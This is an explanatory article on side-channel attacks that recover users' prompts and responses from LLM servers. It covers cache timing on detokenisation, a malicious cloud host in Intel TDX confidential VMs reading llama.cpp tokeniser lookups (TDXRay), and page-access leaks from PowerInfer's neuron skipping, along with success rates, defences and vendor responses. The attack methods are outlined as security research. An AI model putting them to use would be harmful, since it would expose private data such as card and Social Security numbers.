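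In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss and colleagues describe an attack that relies on the tokeniser's shared code and needs no shared data, so private copies of the model would not stop it. The attack can distinguish only 64 sections of the processor's smallest cache. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 500 tokens fall in each section, and a classifier given a single trace identified the token less than 1% of the time. A language model resolved much of the ambiguity by finding text that fitted the whole sequence.

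GPT-4.1 mini classified 56% to 87% of the reconstructed general responses as equivalent to the originals, depending on the setup, and 78% to 93% of the medical ones. Cosine similarity, however, was higher for general responses (76% to 87%) than for medical ones (61% to 76%), so it is unclear how much medical detail the reconstructions preserved.

This attack requires the spy to run on the same processor core as the victim, which is possible only when the core handles two programs at once. It also needs at least 250 training prompts. Turning off core sharing would stop the attack as designed, but it can reduce the processor's performance by 25% to 35%, according to a figure Weiss and colleagues cite.

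### When the cloud host is the attacker

A company that rents a server usually has to trust the cloud provider, which can read the server's memory. Confidential virtual machines are meant to remove the need for that trust. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the provider's own software, called the host, cannot use. Google, Meta, Apple and others have built or explored private AI services on confidential hardware.

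Encryption hides the contents of memory locations but not which locations the processor fetches, much as TLS hides a record's contents but not its length. The host also keeps control of memory management. In Intel's version, TDX, the host can temporarily block a 4,096-byte page. When the virtual machine next needs that page, it stops, and the host learns which page it was. The host can then check the cache to find which 64-byte part of the page the virtual machine read.

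In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used these signals to read prompts during tokenisation. To split a prompt into tokens, llama.cpp looks up fragments of text in a table whose entries stay in the same place until the program restarts. The sequence of entries it reads therefore reveals the prompt, along with fragments the tokeniser tried and rejected. Since tokenisation normally happens on the main processor, running the model on a graphics processor would not prevent the attack.

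Each result in the table comes from 500 prompts that the host observed once each. The first two rows are for single-sentence questions, after a language model had removed the extra fragments. The other rows are for fictitious personal profiles, where a detail counted only if it appeared word for word in the raw output.

| What the host recovered | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average character match | 91.5% | 94.2% |
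| Questions recovered perfectly | 57% | 63% |
| Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Card number, expiry date and security code | 79.2% | 93.6% |

This host identifies each token directly, so it can recover unpredictable text, such as random digits, that defeats an attacker who has to guess words from their lengths. Users would be unlikely to notice the attack, because tokenising a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma.

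The host must first find the table's entries by sending its own prompts. This took about six hours for Llama and must be repeated whenever the program restarts. Hornetz and colleagues assumed in their accuracy tests that this step had already succeeded. They used one-billion-parameter models on a virtual machine with a single processor core, and did not attack a commercial service. They recovered only prompts, although they think a similar attack could recover responses.

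### Who has to fix it

Hornetz and colleagues built a defence that makes all lookups in the tokeniser's table produce indistinguishable patterns of reads. This made lookups 53 to 369 times slower, but each token still took only microseconds. At five microseconds per token, a 10,000-token prompt would take 50 milliseconds to tokenise. They also suggest that the virtual machine check itself for unusual numbers of page faults, and that Intel let customers stop the host from blocking pages.

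Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and six companies that rely on confidential computing for private AI in November 2025. In its security announcement *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds that software inside the virtual machine can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD, in its own *TDXRay*, describes the techniques as known, documented and outside what its confidential virtual machines are designed to prevent. Both companies leave prevention to software developers. Hornetz and colleagues show with their own defence that this is possible for a tokeniser, but they argue that application developers lack practical tools for finding such leaks.

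A developer who protects one table may still leave another leak open. *SparSEEty* assumes that the operator has already hidden the embedding lookups. It attacks PowerInfer, a program that saves work by skipping neurons inactive for a given token. In the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the weights that PowerInfer reads or skips for each neuron fill two memory pages, so the host can tell from page accesses alone whether the neuron was active.

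Identifying one token among 32,000 takes 15 bits. By watching 100 neurons, the host got enough information to recover prompts and responses with a BLEU score above 0.95, where 1 means an exact match of word sequences. The victim's model ran only 3.7% to 7.2% slower. Unlike Hornetz and colleagues' host, this one never queries the service, but it needs a copy of the model's weights. The attack still worked on a model that the operator had adapted with private training the host could not see, after the host increased the number of neurons it watched to 400.

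The attack works only if the server runs the model on ordinary processors and skips inactive neurons. An operator could remove this leak by reading every neuron's weights for every token, but would then lose the reduction in computation that skipping provides. Earlier research put that reduction at 32% for OPT-6.7B, one of the models tested.
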